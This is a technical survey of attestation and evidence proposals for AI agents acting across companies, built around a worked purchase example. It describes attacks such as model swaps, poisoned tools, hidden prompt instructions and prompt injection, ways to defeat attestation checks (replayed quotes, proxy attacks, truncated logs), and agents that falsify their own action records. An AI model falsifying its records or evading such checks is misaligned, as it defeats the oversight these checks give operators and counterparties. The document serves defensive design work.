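*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, June 2025) defines eight claims. They cover the agent's identity, its capabilities, the policies that constrain it, the version of that declaration, a fingerprint of its main model, an answer to a challenge, tokens for its submodules, and endorsements from a registry or certifying authority. In Huang's examples, an agent plans with search methods such as A*, uses the models llama3-8b and gpt-4.5-turbo, and can browse the web, run code and delegate work. A policy caps the model's temperature (how random its output is) at 0.8.

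No chip can measure most of this. If Firm A's code wrote "A*" into the token, AMD's processor would sign a hash of the token whether or not the agent used A* to plan. Even the model fingerprint may be an identifier instead of a hash. Huang relies on third parties to vouch for the claims, and the Verifier checks their signatures. But an endorsement has fields only for the issuer, the type of certificate and the signature, so E would have to find out elsewhere what the third party tested.

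Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, contrast their draft of 23 February with Huang's. They want claims that a Verifier can check cryptographically instead of abstract capabilities. They define eleven general claims and two for mobile networks. Only three are always hashes, one each for the model's weights and architecture, its computational graph, and the policy on what inputs the agent may work with. The rest can be text, lists or numbers, and one of them is again a list of capabilities.

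The table groups most of these claims by what could support them if Firm A used the profile. The right-hand column is an inference, because Messous and colleagues give only general advice, such as tying claims to hardware where possible and checking them against authoritative registries.

| Claim | Form | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, computational graph | hash | measured code that hashes the model file before loading it, and a Reference Value |
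| Input policy | hash | measured code that enforces the policy, and a copy of its text |
| Allowed endpoints, capabilities | list | measured code that refuses everything else |
| Data retention, such as "none" or "24h" | text | measured code that somebody has read |
| List of software the agent depends on | link, hash or short list | a comparison with the measured image |
| Training data, training region, privacy parameter | text, list or number | only a statement from whoever trained the model |
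| Model identifier, owner | text | a registry that connects the name with a key |

The training row is the weakest. The privacy parameter, for example, describes how strictly the trainer limited the influence of any single record on the model. Training ended before A's machine started, perhaps on another company's computers, so A can't recover that number from anything it measures now. Yet the same signed token contains both the privacy parameter and the model hash, so E could easily believe that the hardware supports both equally.

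The list of allowed endpoints would give a standard name to part of the layout list that a composite reading of the purchase requires. But it cannot hold the endpoints' keys, and it does not show which endpoints the agent called for a given order, which is what E wants to know.

Neither draft has a claim for the system prompt, which Messous and colleagues mention as a possible future target along with tools. A hash is a poor fit for a prompt. Adding a comma changes the hash as completely as deleting a spending limit does, so E would learn that the wording had changed but not whether the change mattered. A readable rule that measured code enforces, such as "a person approves every order above $10,000", would be more useful to E. A hash makes more sense for model weights, because nobody can read them and any change may alter the agent's behavior.

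### An agent with several models

The draft by Messous and colleagues goes furthest of the five in treating an agent as a composition. It uses EAT submodules so that a platform's token can contain a submodule for each agent, and an agent's submodule can contain one for each of its models. Components with different owners can each have a nested token, which the component's owner may sign with its own key.

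The fullest example begins at the hardware. The platform's token encloses one for the TEE, which encloses one for the agent, which encloses entries for two models from different companies. The links between them work as follows:

- The chip's signed report covers the TEE's launch digest, and that digest covers the agent's code and configuration.
- The agent's operator signs the agent's token with a key that the platform's owner has endorsed.
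- Each model's provider signs its model, and the agent's runtime checks the signature before loading it.

A Lead Verifier checks the platform's signature and passes each inner token to a Verifier that holds the right trust anchors for that token's owner. If any submodule fails verification, the Lead Verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy permits partial trust, for instance when only a minor auxiliary model fails.

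This example has several owners but one machine. Layered attestation works here because the runtime loads the models itself, and it would also work in the purchase if Provider B delivered its model to A. For a model that stays on the provider's servers, the draft recommends only that the submodule contain an identifier the Verifier can match with an Endorsement from the provider. It has no example of a sub-agent that runs on another operator's machine, as Firm D's does.

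Huang's proposal also allows nested tokens. Each inner token must list its own capabilities and be signed by the same authority or another recognized one. Huang created a new claim for nesting, although EAT already has one, and didn't specify how the outer token should prove that the inner ones belong to it.

### Attesting at each decision

A credential that an agent received at enrollment a month ago is weak evidence about the model it runs today. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) therefore proposes letting a Relying Party demand a new attestation for every authorization decision in high-stakes uses.

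In the purchase, E would send a nonce and perhaps a policy. A's agent would return the nonce with either ordinary Evidence or a zero-knowledge proof, but never both. A zero-knowledge proof lets a Verifier confirm that a statement about hidden data is true without seeing the data. The answer would also include details of the jurisdiction and of where the data must stay, and a timestamp, which E would check against a window of at most 300 seconds.

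In a prototype, producing a proof took about 187 milliseconds and checking one took less than 5. Damodaran calls these figures preliminary. If they held up, A's agent would need about 37 seconds of computation an hour to produce proofs for 200 orders, so checking every order would add little computation.

According to the protocol's overview, the proof shows that the agent carried out a task correctly on an authorized model, but Damodaran's example of a statement to prove can't support that claim. The example is that the hash of the agent's configuration matches an enrolled value. An agent with a copy of the approved configuration on its disk could prove this while running a different one. To exclude that, the hardware would have to measure the configuration in use, and the proof would have to refer to that measurement.

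Damodaran's threat model is more cautious than the overview. The protocol doesn't detect new weights or fine-tuning after enrollment, even though it is meant to prove that an agent runs an authorized model. It also misses changes in behavior after the agent condenses its context or reads text containing hostile instructions (prompt injection). Damodaran warns that a valid attestation from an agent whose behavior has drifted gives a false signal, and suggests combining the protocol with separate records of who delegated the task and what the agent produced.

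PTV treats an agent as one Attester, but it allows a proxy to attest for a device without a hardware root of trust, such as an old industrial controller. This wouldn't give Firm C an Attesting Environment, because a proxy in front of its price tool would receive the tool's replies but not the code that produced them.

### Recording what the agent did

Even with a perfect description of A's agent, E would not know whether the agent asked D for a price. Two of the drafts record actions.

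*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for an agent's whole session. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool's result, a piece of the model's reasoning or a system event. A tool call has a name, its arguments and an identifier that links it to the result. The record also names the model and its provider. A signature over the record exposes later changes. Vendors now use different formats for agent logs, so a common format would let one auditor read them all.

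A full session record would reveal too much to a supplier. It could show E the agent's prompts, its reasoning about E's prices and the offers of E's competitors.

Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, covers a single action instead. The proposal centers on an "action evidence package", a signed record of what an agent did, under whose authority and with what outcome. Sokolov suggests these claims for it:

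- an identifier for the action, which helps a receiver spot duplicates
- a hash of the mandate that authorized the action
- a hash of the request, taken at the point where it can have an effect
- a hash of the outcome
- a hash of the platform's Evidence, or of an Attestation Result about the platform
- optionally, a hash of the previous record and a reference for auditors

As with a hashed prompt, an outsider can test guesses at the supplier and the amount.

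In Sokolov's example, a person allows an agent to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. The Verifier judges the machine. The Relying Party then checks that the mandate is valid, that it covers the supplier and amount, that the hashes match the records it has seen, that nobody has used the identifier before, and that the Verifier's result still applies. Sokolov separates the two judgments because a healthy machine can place an unauthorized order. An affirming result about A's virtual machine would not show E whether anyone at A had approved the purchase.

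The record and the platform's Evidence have to refer to each other. If only the record contained a hash of a hardware report, A's software could write a new record and attach it to the same report. Sokolov therefore requires the outcome's hash to contribute to the data that the hardware signs if a deployment claims to detect forged outcomes. Firm A's agent could meet this requirement by including the record's hash in the data it hashes to fill the 64 free bytes of its SEV-SNP report.

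### Two runs on an emulated TPM

Sokolov tested this link in the preprint that proposed combining action records with RATS, using one workstation and a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated start-up put values into registers 0 to 3, with a made-up digest in register 3 in place of the hash of a real model. Sokolov then hashed the outcome of an invented action together with a fresh nonce, and the emulated TPM signed this hash and the register values, producing a signed report called a quote. A minimal substitute for a Verifier checked the signature and the nonce and compared the register values with a recorded good state.

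| Case | What Sokolov presented | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | a new quote from the approved state | Attested | signature, nonce and registers all match |
| Changed model digest | a quote with a different value in register 3 | Contested | the signature is valid but the registers don't match |
| Replayed quote | the first quote, in answer to a new nonce | Expired | the nonce is wrong |
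| Forged outcome | a different outcome with the first quote | rejected | the signed data don't match the outcome |

The changed digest matters most to someone in E's position. The action record was well formed and properly authorized, and only the register showed the swap. Sokolov's scheme has nine pairs of verdicts, combining three on the platform with three on authorization. The action was authorized throughout this run, so the run covered three of the nine.

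The August draft describes a later run in which Sokolov replaced the substitute with a real Verifier, the open-source one from Project Veraison, and ran it locally. The TPM was still an emulator. This time the hash of the outcome went into register 4, and the quote covered registers 1 to 4. The Verifier returned signed EAR tokens with the numbers that AR4SI defines for each aspect of an Attester.

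| Case | Programs in memory | Other aspects | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 2, affirming | 0, no conclusion | affirming |
| Different outcome in register 4 | 33, warning | 0, no conclusion | contraindicated |
| One byte of the signed report altered | 99, contraindicated | 99, contraindicated | contraindicated |

The existing vocabulary fits actions badly, as the middle row shows. Only the outcome of an action had changed, but the Verifier reported a warning about programs because AR4SI has no number for what a program did. Sokolov asks the working group whether it should add one. If E, the Relying Party, checked only the number for programs, it would see a warning even though the summary indicates rejection.

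This Verifier's TPM scheme never compared the nonce in the quote with the nonce it had sent, so an old quote with a valid signature and matching registers could still get an affirming verdict. Sokolov didn't test this by submitting a replayed quote. The flaw shows that a protocol can include nonces without the Verifier checking them. It is in a reference scheme that volunteers maintain, not a commercial service, and Sokolov describes a small fix, which is to extract the nonce from the quote and let the policy compare it.

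The Reference Value was artificial too. It already included the outcome of the one invented action, which no Verifier could know in advance. For real use, Sokolov would have the Verifier store the approved register value from before the action and calculate the rest, in the same notation as the DICE rule:

expected register = H( approved register || hash of the record )

The Verifier would then combine this with the other registers and compare the result with the signed one. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so A would need a TPM for this method or have to rely on the 64 bytes alone.

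Sokolov states that both runs used emulated hardware and a synthetic action record, and that the first also skipped the manufacturer's Endorsements. The second used neither the new action claims nor a bundle containing both record and platform Evidence, and it didn't have the Verifier assess authorization. At the time of the preprint, the script and logs of the first run were available only on request. Together, the runs support the modest conclusion that a Verifier can detect when someone has replaced the outcome or the measured digest, if it performs every check it should.

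### Where the proposals stand

No IETF working group has adopted any of the five drafts. Three of them, by Huang, Damodaran and Sokolov, list the RATS group in their headers, but that only shows which group each author hopes will read their draft.

| Draft | Latest known version | Status | How it treats an agent's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 00, 13 June 2025 | expired in December 2025 | nested tokens for submodules |
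| Messous and colleagues | 01, 23 February 2026 | expiry date passed on 27 August 2026 | several agents, models and owners on one platform |
| Damodaran | 00, 5 April 2026 | expires on 7 October 2026 | one agent, possibly behind a proxy |
| Birkholz, Heldt and Steele | 01, 31 August 2026 | active | one session, including its tool calls |
| Sokolov | 06, 31 August 2026 | expires on 4 March 2027 | one action record and the platform beneath it |

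Damodaran's April version revises a draft dated 31 March. The earlier draft also specified a consensus protocol for permanent audit trails, but the April version keeps little more of that protocol than a label and an error code.

The work on conversation records has come closest to finding a working group. In slides of the same title, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2025) asked the IETF for a small new group or, failing that, for VCON to take on the work. VCON standardizes records of conversations between people. At the IETF's 126th meeting, VCON heard a presentation of the work as a possible extension. According to the IETF's minutes, Jonathan Rosenberg suggested updating VCON's charter to include agent sessions once the group had met its current milestones. A separate draft in the IETF's archive would combine the two kinds of record.

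Sokolov has registered a file type for action evidence packages, and notes that registration does not imply any review of the format. In the draft, Sokolov also asks the RATS working group whether existing mechanisms already cover its pattern. If they do, this view comes close to the first one, that the architecture covers agents as it stands. The remaining work would then be to agree on the names and meanings of a few claims.

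### Who publishes the expected hash

Even if Provider B's Evidence contained a hash of its model's weights, Supplier E could not interpret that 48-byte number without a Reference Value from someone E trusts. What E learns from the hash depends on where that value comes from.

The model claim is most useful for a model with public weights, because the developer can publish the hash and anyone can download the file and confirm it. E's Verifier could then detect a provider that advertises one model and runs a smaller one, the sort of swap Zhang and colleagues looked for among unofficial resellers.

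If the weights are private, only B can supply the value. E could then detect a swap but would learn nothing about how the model behaves, as with Firm A's own Reference Value. If B gave an outside evaluator access, the evaluator could test those exact weights and publish the hash alongside its findings. However, B may prefer to keep the hash confidential.

Messous and colleagues recommend hashing a model's file rather than the weights in memory, but the same public weights have a different hash in each file format and at each precision. If a developer distributes a model in three formats, each at two precisions, the Verifier needs six Reference Values. The hash only identifies the file on disk, so the Verifier also has to know that the measured code loads this file and uses no other.

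For a model behind a cloud API, Messous and colleagues propose using the model's identifier and the provider's Endorsement. A's token would name B's model, and the Verifier would look for a signed statement from B about a model of that name. But A's software wrote the name, and B's statement is about the model in general. Neither comes from the server that answered A's request, so if that server switched to another model without notice, the evidence E sees would not change. The Endorsement would still be useful as evidence of what B has promised, and E could hold B to it in a dispute.

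Sokolov concedes that proving a particular model version requires operators to measure the model into the attested state, which many don't do today, although Linux can already measure files as it loads them. Even then, an outsider couldn't confirm an answer by running the same model on the same question, because model outputs are usually partly random. Attestation would link the answer to the measured state without proving that the model had to give that answer. Sokolov points to cryptographic proofs of the model's computation as a complementary approach.

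### An agent that keeps its own record

Firm A's code writes the record of A's actions. The signature on the record is still valid if A's agent records D's offered price of $95 as $90, or leaves out a first negotiation that went badly.

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele accept this objection in their security section. A signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true, and an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. An attacker with the signing key can also forge or backdate records. The three had promised in their slides cryptographic proof that "recorded = actual behavior", which the format can't provide.

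They reply that the format is mainly for detecting misconduct afterwards, not preventing it. They recommend keeping signing keys in protected hardware, getting timestamps from an independent service and submitting records to a public append-only log. The last two measures stop A from rewriting its history after a dispute begins, though they can't correct an entry that was false from the start.

Sokolov notes that linking each record to the one before doesn't prevent truncation, where A shows only the earlier part of the chain, or equivocation, where A shows different histories to different people. If A's chain has 43 entries and the last two record a failed check on D, A can give E the first 41, and every link will be correct. Another draft in the IETF's archive sets a stricter standard for evidence of agents' actions, requiring that outsiders be able to detect omissions without the operator's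 cooperation.

Sokolov claims less for the action evidence package than the objection assumes. Tying a record to the platform saves the Relying Party from depending on a free-standing log, but the outcome in the record is still self-reported. "Composition does not dissolve trust assumptions; it relocates them", the draft concludes. On Firm A's machine, the trust would move to the code that writes the records. If the launch digest covered that code and tied the signing key to it, and someone independent had read the code, E could trust the record about as much as it trusts the code. The layout list depends on the same conditions, which few deployments meet.

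E can check one action itself by hashing the order it received and comparing the result with the hash in A's record. If the hashes differ, either the record or the order is wrong. E has no copy of the messages between A and D, so for those it depends on what A's code recorded.

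## The view that each operator should vouch for its own agent

The third view accepts that Supplier E has to rely on Firm A and makes that reliance explicit. Each operator checks its own agent and vouches for it to the companies it deals with, and nobody assembles joint Evidence for the whole system.

Companies already do something similar inside their own networks. SPIFFE is a standard for giving running programs an identity through short-lived credentials, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes how SPIRE assigns credentials to programs. The SPIRE server first verifies the identity of each host. Software on the host then queries the operating system or container platform about each program running there. SPIFFE covers only identity, so a separate system has to decide what each program may do.

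An outsider who accepts such a credential relies on the company that issued it, because that company runs the server, the host and the program. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a competing identity protocol for agents, reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, but that SPIFFE can't carry an identity from one agent protocol to another.

### One order under Agent Trust Infrastructure

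*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a preprint by Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, applies this idea to agents of different companies. Every organisation runs its own certificate authority, called an AgentCA. Two organisations federate by exchanging only their authorities' public keys, and they have no common root authority. Each authority may vouch only for its own organisation's agents, so someone who stole D's signing key could create false agents of D but not of A.

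The purchase isn't one of Nguyen and Husain's examples, but A's order to E would go roughly as follows under their full design. A and E have already exchanged keys, and A's authority has given A's agent an identity token that lists the approved model and tools and includes a hash of the approved system prompt.

1. A's agent signs the order with its private key and attaches the token. A's host adds a signed report of the model, tools and prompt that the agent is using now.
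2. A proxy in front of E's agent checks the signature on the order. The agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, so nobody can simply choose another agent's identifier.
3. The proxy checks that A's authority signed the token, that the token hasn't expired and that E hasn't revoked it.
4. The proxy compares the report with the approved values in the token and refuses the order if they differ.
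5. E's agent processes the order. Fixed rules, which run outside the language model, check each database read and write.
6. E records each allowed action in a signed log, in which every entry includes a hash of the one before.

E would have to change one of the rules in step 5. In the tests, that rule let requests from other organisations read records but never write them, which would block every order. E would have to let A's agent create orders up to some limit. E could keep the rule against processing the same transaction twice.

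### What the tests found

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handled university work such as admissions and financial aid. The security tests used two of the eight, and most of the attacks took place inside one. There were 14 attacks and six ordinary tasks. The researchers ran each attack with five wordings on five language models, three times each, for 75 trials per attack. The models were small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Five judge models voted on whether each attack had failed, and four of them were also under test.

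The researchers added the checks one group at a time. The average share of attacks stopped, which they call containment, rose from 43% with no checks to 49% with signatures, 61% with certificates, 76% with the comparison of model, tools and prompt, and 84% with the database rules.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
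| Someone replaces its web-search tool with a poisoned one | 79% | 100% |
| Someone adds a hidden instruction to its system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a transaction that is already complete | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions arrive in data that the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

Without checks, an attack failed only when the model refused. The model swap always succeeded because the replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job and nothing in its behavior revealed the swap.

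The three results of 100% show only that the comparison works when the program receives true values. The experimenters recorded an approved value, changed the running one and had a program compare the two, so any correct program would detect every change.

The overall figure also depends on which attacks are included. Every attack counts equally, so adding more attacks that no check targets would lower it. For three of the 14 attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran only the baseline and the step that stops the attack, and inferred the other results. For the other 11, containment rose from 40% to 80%. Scores moved by 10 to 25 points between steps for attacks that no check targets, and Nguyen and Husain treat differences of that size as noise.

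The checks hardly affected ordinary work. The agents completed 91% of the ordinary tasks without them and 92% with them. All the checks on one request took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, most of it spent verifying signatures. At A's 200 orders an hour, that would come to about 0.035 seconds of computation per hour. The timing left out hashing the system prompt, and the simulation had no network traffic or report from a calling agent.

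### The tested system and the released one

The signed report in step 1 exists only in a software package that Nguyen and Husain released separately. Their results come from the simulation, where the comparisons ran in the same process as the agents. The simulation's monitor examined the agent about to handle a request, and no organisation sent another a report on its own agent.

They nevertheless credit the receiver's check of the calling agent with stopping the model, tool and prompt attacks. Their tests support a narrower claim, that a company can catch an unapproved change to its own agent before the agent acts. That would help Firm A, but Supplier E needs the cross-company check, and nobody has yet published a test of it.

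The tool check was also weaker than a hash of the code, because it compared the names of the tool's module and function. An edit that kept both names would presumably pass.

The monitor checked configurations only where a request entered the federation. If the first agent passed the request to another organisation, the only check on entry there was whether that partner had been revoked. In one demonstration, Organisation 1 told Organisation 2 to mark a student as graduated. The request passed the signature, certificate and configuration checks at Organisation 1, and only the database rule stopped it at Organisation 2. Nguyen and Husain say a real deployment would send the signature and certificate with every hop and check the receiving agent there, but they did not build this.

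### Firm A on both sides of the comparison

In RFC 9334's terms, the order to E divides roles unusually. Nguyen and Husain don't use these roles, so the mapping is an inference from their design.

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Attester | A's agent and its host |
| Attesting Environment | reporting software on A's host, with no hardware isolation |
| Endorser | nobody outside A |
| Reference Value Provider | A's certificate authority |
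| Verifier | E's proxy |
| Relying Party | E's ordering system |

E does its own verification, with A's public key as its trust anchor. The agent carries the token like a passport, but the token contains expected values, not an independent Verifier's verdict. Firm A supplies both the expected values and the claims, so E's proxy can detect only a mismatch between them. Which changes this check catches depends on who made them.

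| Change to the model | Approved value in the token | Value in the report | Result at E |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee of A switches it without approval | old | new | refused |
| An intruder who controls A's host switches it and falsifies the report | old | old | accepted |
| A's management approves a cheaper one | new | new | accepted |
| Provider B serves a different one under the same name | old | old | accepted |

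Nguyen and Husain acknowledge the second case and say that reports backed by a TPM or TEE would strengthen the design. This hardware would make it much harder for the intruder to falsify the report, but it wouldn't affect the third case, where E could at least see the new model's name in the token.

The fourth follows from how the system appears to identify models. The simulation's published output uses names such as "openai/gpt-4o-mini", and A's host has only the name it requested from B.

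### Why a supplier might accept A's word

E already relies on A's word in ordinary trade. It ships goods before A pays, under a contract that makes A responsible for its own orders. If A's agent orders 1,000 units instead of 100, E's claim is against A, whichever model the agent used. With a signed token, A also can't easily deny later that it vouched for the agent and its configuration.

This approach also avoids several costs of joint Evidence:

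- E needs a key for each customer, and no Reference Values for processors, GPUs or other companies' software.
- B and D don't have to reveal their Evidence to E, with whom they have no contract.
- Firm C can take part on the same terms as everyone else, although its price tool runs on ordinary hardware.

The hardware-based views also rely on A when A supplies the Reference Value for an image that no outsider can match to source code. The chip's advantage in that case is that it protects against the intruder in the second row.

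Contracts are much weaker protection against a customer who intends to cheat. E has to discover the breach before it can claim, and a claim over a $300 order would cost more than it recovered. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, uses the term "federated governance" for organisations that run agents together under agreed rules. It warns that misaligned incentives cause new failures in this setting, but it leaves out cases where the people behind an agent break the rules, which is when E would most want independent Evidence.

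### Other proposals built on the operator's word

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a related proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose affiliations include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs an identity. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own version by 9 September 2026. Adoption puts the proposal ahead of the individual drafts on agent claims.

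In this model, an organisation assesses its agent whenever it issues or renews a short-lived credential. The assessment can draw on TEE evidence, software measurements, information from the hosting platform or "operator assertions". The July version doesn't require any particular mechanism, evidence format or type of Verifier. A's credential could rest on a signed hardware report and D's on a line in a configuration file, and E could tell the difference only if the credentials included that optional information. In RATS terms, A's issuer acts as a Verifier for A's own agent.

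Each company also judges the requests it receives when an agent needs a service in another company. The agent exchanges its current token for a grant and presents the grant to the other company's authorization server, which decides whether to issue an access token.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) deals with an agent whose tools change after the check. It proposes a certificate that names the model's provider, identifier and version and contains a hash of the agent's list of tools. While the agent runs, software hashes the current list and allows access only if

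hash(current tools) = hash(tools in the certificate)

If A's agent added a sixth company's price service at 9:04, the hashes would no longer match, and the agent would lose access until somebody approved a new certificate. Changes to the agent's memory or preferences don't affect the hash, so ordinary use doesn't require new approval.

The list includes a hash of the source code for an open-source tool, but only a hash of the public description (its name, version, and request and reply formats) for a closed one. Firm C could therefore change how it calculates prices without changing the hash.

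### What Supplier E learns about B and D

In Nguyen and Husain's released package, the company that receives a request checks the agent that sent it. In the purchase, A's agent sends every request. It calls B for the model, C for a price and D for the negotiation, then places the order with E. If B, C, D and E all installed the package, they could all check A's agent, but nobody outside B and D would check those two.

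Under the full design, D's own monitor could refuse to answer if D's agent didn't match D's approved configuration, but A would have to take D's word that the monitor ran. To check D, A would need D's reply to carry a token and report, as A's own request does. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft whose expiry date passed on 16 September, meets part of this need. It requires both sides to authenticate each other, usually through a gateway at each company's boundary. A would then know that it was dealing with D, but not which model or prompt D's agent was using.

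Even if A checks D each time, as hop-by-hop checking requires, E wouldn't see the result. E could learn from A's token the name of B's model and perhaps that D's negotiation service is on the list of tools. It would learn nothing about B's server or D's enclave, and it would have no independent evidence that A refuses to use a provider that fails the check.

King and colleagues do require each request to carry a signed record of the agents through which authority passed. If D placed the order on A's behalf, the record would show E every company in the chain. But D only returns a price to A, which then places the order itself, so D isn't in the chain of authority that ends at E. If A gave D a token like those described in Niyikiza's *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (2026), it would limit the tools and arguments D's agent may use but wouldn't show that agent's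 state.

Claims for losses go back along the same hops. If D's altered agent returns a false price and E loses $5,000, E can claim from A, and A can claim from D. This works only if each contract passes the loss on. If D's contract limits its liability to its $100 fee, A has to cover the other $4,900, and E recovers its money only if A can pay.

### Where checking one hop at a time runs out

*AIP* objects to an IETF draft that ties an agent's credential to its owner. It concedes that such a credential works between two parties, but not when an agent delegates to another agent that then delegates again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends the objection to federation in general, because an agent's actions may cross four or five organisational boundaries and no organisation can assemble or verify the whole chain alone. The problems it lists as unsolved include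 whose evidence should count when a chain causes harm, how much information each company must keep, and how a server should treat a statement from an organisation it has never dealt with.

Federation also has to be set up in advance. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual Internet-Draft from July, points out that this doesn't suit a setting where agents from many organisations meet for the first time. If every pair of organisations exchanges keys, eight organisations need 28 exchanges and 1,000 need 499,500. In practice, companies would exchange keys only with partners, which works for A's regular suppliers but not for a supplier that A's agent finds during a task.

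Reece wants E to be able to check a request from such a stranger without a prior agreement and without contacting the stranger's servers during the call. This makes it harder to revoke a credential quickly. If E updates its list of revoked credentials once an hour, a thief who has the key of A's agent could place orders for up to an hour after A reported the theft. The draft sets requirements for a solution but doesn't offer one. In ATI every organisation keeps its own revocation list, so A would have to notify each partner. Nguyen and Husain haven't measured how long recovery would take.

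A dispute over a bad price would also need records from several companies, since A and D each log only their own actions. Reece requires that such records fit together into one account and that nobody can alter them unnoticed. ATI's log meets only part of that requirement. Its checks caught every edited entry in a short test but, as with Sokolov's linked records, they can't detect when someone removes entries from the end.

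## Whether the evidence shows that the parts worked together

In a dispute over a bad price, someone has to combine records from several companies into one account. Supplier E faces a similar task earlier, when it decides whether to accept the order. It may have genuine reports from A's, B's and D's machines but no good reason to believe that those machines worked on this order. The three views differ first on how far signatures can link the machines to the order.

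In a router, the chassis is evidence that the parts worked together, but the parts involved in the purchase share no chassis. If Provider B owns hundreds of servers, a report from one that sat idle all day is as valid as a report from the one that answered A.

### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

The problem arises even with a single virtual machine. An Intel or AMD report identifies the software and the chip, but not the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* describes proxy attacks, in which an operator combines valid reports from different machines. For example, the operator could run a confidential virtual machine on hardware in its own office, where it can tap the memory bus with equipment costing less than $1,000. It could then present the virtual machine's report alongside a TPM quote from a reputable data center.

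The proposed remedy, Data Center Execution Assurance, relies on two roots of trust that record the same boot. Intel's quote and the virtual machine's TPM quote both cover the virtual firmware, its configuration, the kernel and the applications. A Verifier can check that the quotes agree on all of these, since the firmware value alone isn't distinctive enough. The host also locks the TPM's signing key to the measured state of the host's software, so a host with altered software can't use the key. The researchers built this on Intel machines in Google's cloud and proved in a formal model that it resists malicious host software. They assume that a cloud company won't physically attack its own servers, because it would lose more if discovered than it could gain.

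This method can't link A to B. Two quotes about one virtual machine have to agree because they describe the same software. A's and B's reports describe different programs on different processors, so they share no value unless someone adds one to both.

### The binding rule in RFC 9999

The standard for CMW collections, RFC 9999, requires the Evidence to be linked, at least for devices. Under Section 8.2, if a collection holds the Evidence for composite or layered attestation "of a single device", all of that Evidence "MUST be cryptographically bound together" so that an attacker can't replace a compromised device's report with a healthy device's.

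Birkholz and colleagues make the Attester that creates the collection responsible for showing that the parts worked together. It can sign the whole collection, in which case it should use an attestation key and protect it accordingly. It can also link the items with identifiers, claims (such as a nonce that appears in each), or signatures and hashes between them.

The rule applies to the purchase only if A, B and D count as one device. RFC 9999 also allows a collection to carry messages about several devices, and section 8.2 has no requirement for that case. If the agent is a composite device, A must bind the items. Otherwise, the protocol that carries the collection has to specify which combinations of messages it allows and how to protect them.

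The rule also doesn't protect E from A. It stops somebody else from swapping reports, but it relies on the Attester to collect the right ones. In the purchase, A collects them, and A wants E to accept the order.

### Ways to tie reports together

With an **outer signature**, A signs the whole collection, and any later change invalidates the signature. The Secure Processor on A's hardware signs only its own reports, so A would have to put a hash of the collection in the report's 64 free bytes, or put the hash of another key there and sign the collection with that key. Either way, E learns which items A chose.

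A shared nonce is the easiest link to arrange, because every Attester accepts a nonce. It shows that all the reports are newer than the nonce, but not that the machines had any contact. The Verifier also has to compare the nonce values. Sokolov would require any finished profile to reject a record with a missing or wrong nonce if the profile claims that the record and the platform report are from the same period.

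With a **linking digest**, one report contains the hash of another. Two reports can't each contain the other's hash, because each would have to exist before the other. If A's report includes the hash of B's, then B's report can refer to A only through something A made earlier, such as A's request or public key. Both sides must also hash identical bytes. "Price:95" and "Price: 95" mean the same but have different hashes, so Sokolov requires a profile to define the exact bytes.

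Richardson and colleagues give each Attester an optional user-data field, besides the nonce, for data that an application wants to tie to the report. Their example is an authentication key that a confidential workload holds. The report ties this key to the measured software. The key can then sign messages or secure a connection, but the report alone does not provide evidence about any particular message.

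Richardson and colleagues name two kinds of binder for a collection. One is the Lead Attester's signature, which can also cover a nonce sent to every part. The other is a "projection", which they describe only as a sorted set of pairs, each with a source and a destination. For a server, the pairs might connect GPU 1 and GPU 2 to the virtual machine. The draft doesn't specify who signs the set or what counts as a connection.

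Sorting the pairs means putting every source before whatever depends on it, which is impossible if the connections form a loop. Agents often form loops, as when B's model tells A's agent to ask D for a price and A's agent passes D's price back to B's model. To avoid loops, the list would have to connect individual messages instead of companies, which would make it much like a record of actions.

The table compares these methods on three cases. The entries are inferences from the definitions, not test results.

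| Method | An outsider swaps B's report after A has finished | A reuses yesterday's report from B | B's report is new but comes from a server that did no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer signature by A | detected | not detected | not detected |
| Shared nonce | detected, unless the outsider gets another server to answer the same nonce | detected | not detected |
| Hash of B's report inside A's | detected | not detected | not detected |
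| Key in B's user-data field | detected if that key signed B's reply | not detected | detected if B's reply needs that key's signature |
| Projection signed by A | detected if the pairs identify each report | not detected | not detected |

### Binding the purchase

A can combine several of these methods with the hardware it has. The following exchange applies the device methods to the agent and assumes that every Verifier accepts E's nonce.

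1. E sends A a nonce, and A passes it to B and D.
2. B's virtual machine collects its GPU reports. It then requests an Intel quote and fills the quote's 64 free bytes with a hash of the nonce, its public key and the GPU reports.
3. D's enclave returns an Intel quote that covers the nonce and D's public key.
4. A's code hashes the two sets of Evidence and combines them with the nonce, its own connection key and its layout list.
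5. A's Secure Processor puts the result into A's report and signs it.
6. A sends E the order with all the reports, the layout list and the keys.

In the notation of the DICE rule, A's 64 bytes are:

H( nonce || H(A's key) || H(layout list) || H(B's Evidence) || H(D's Evidence) )

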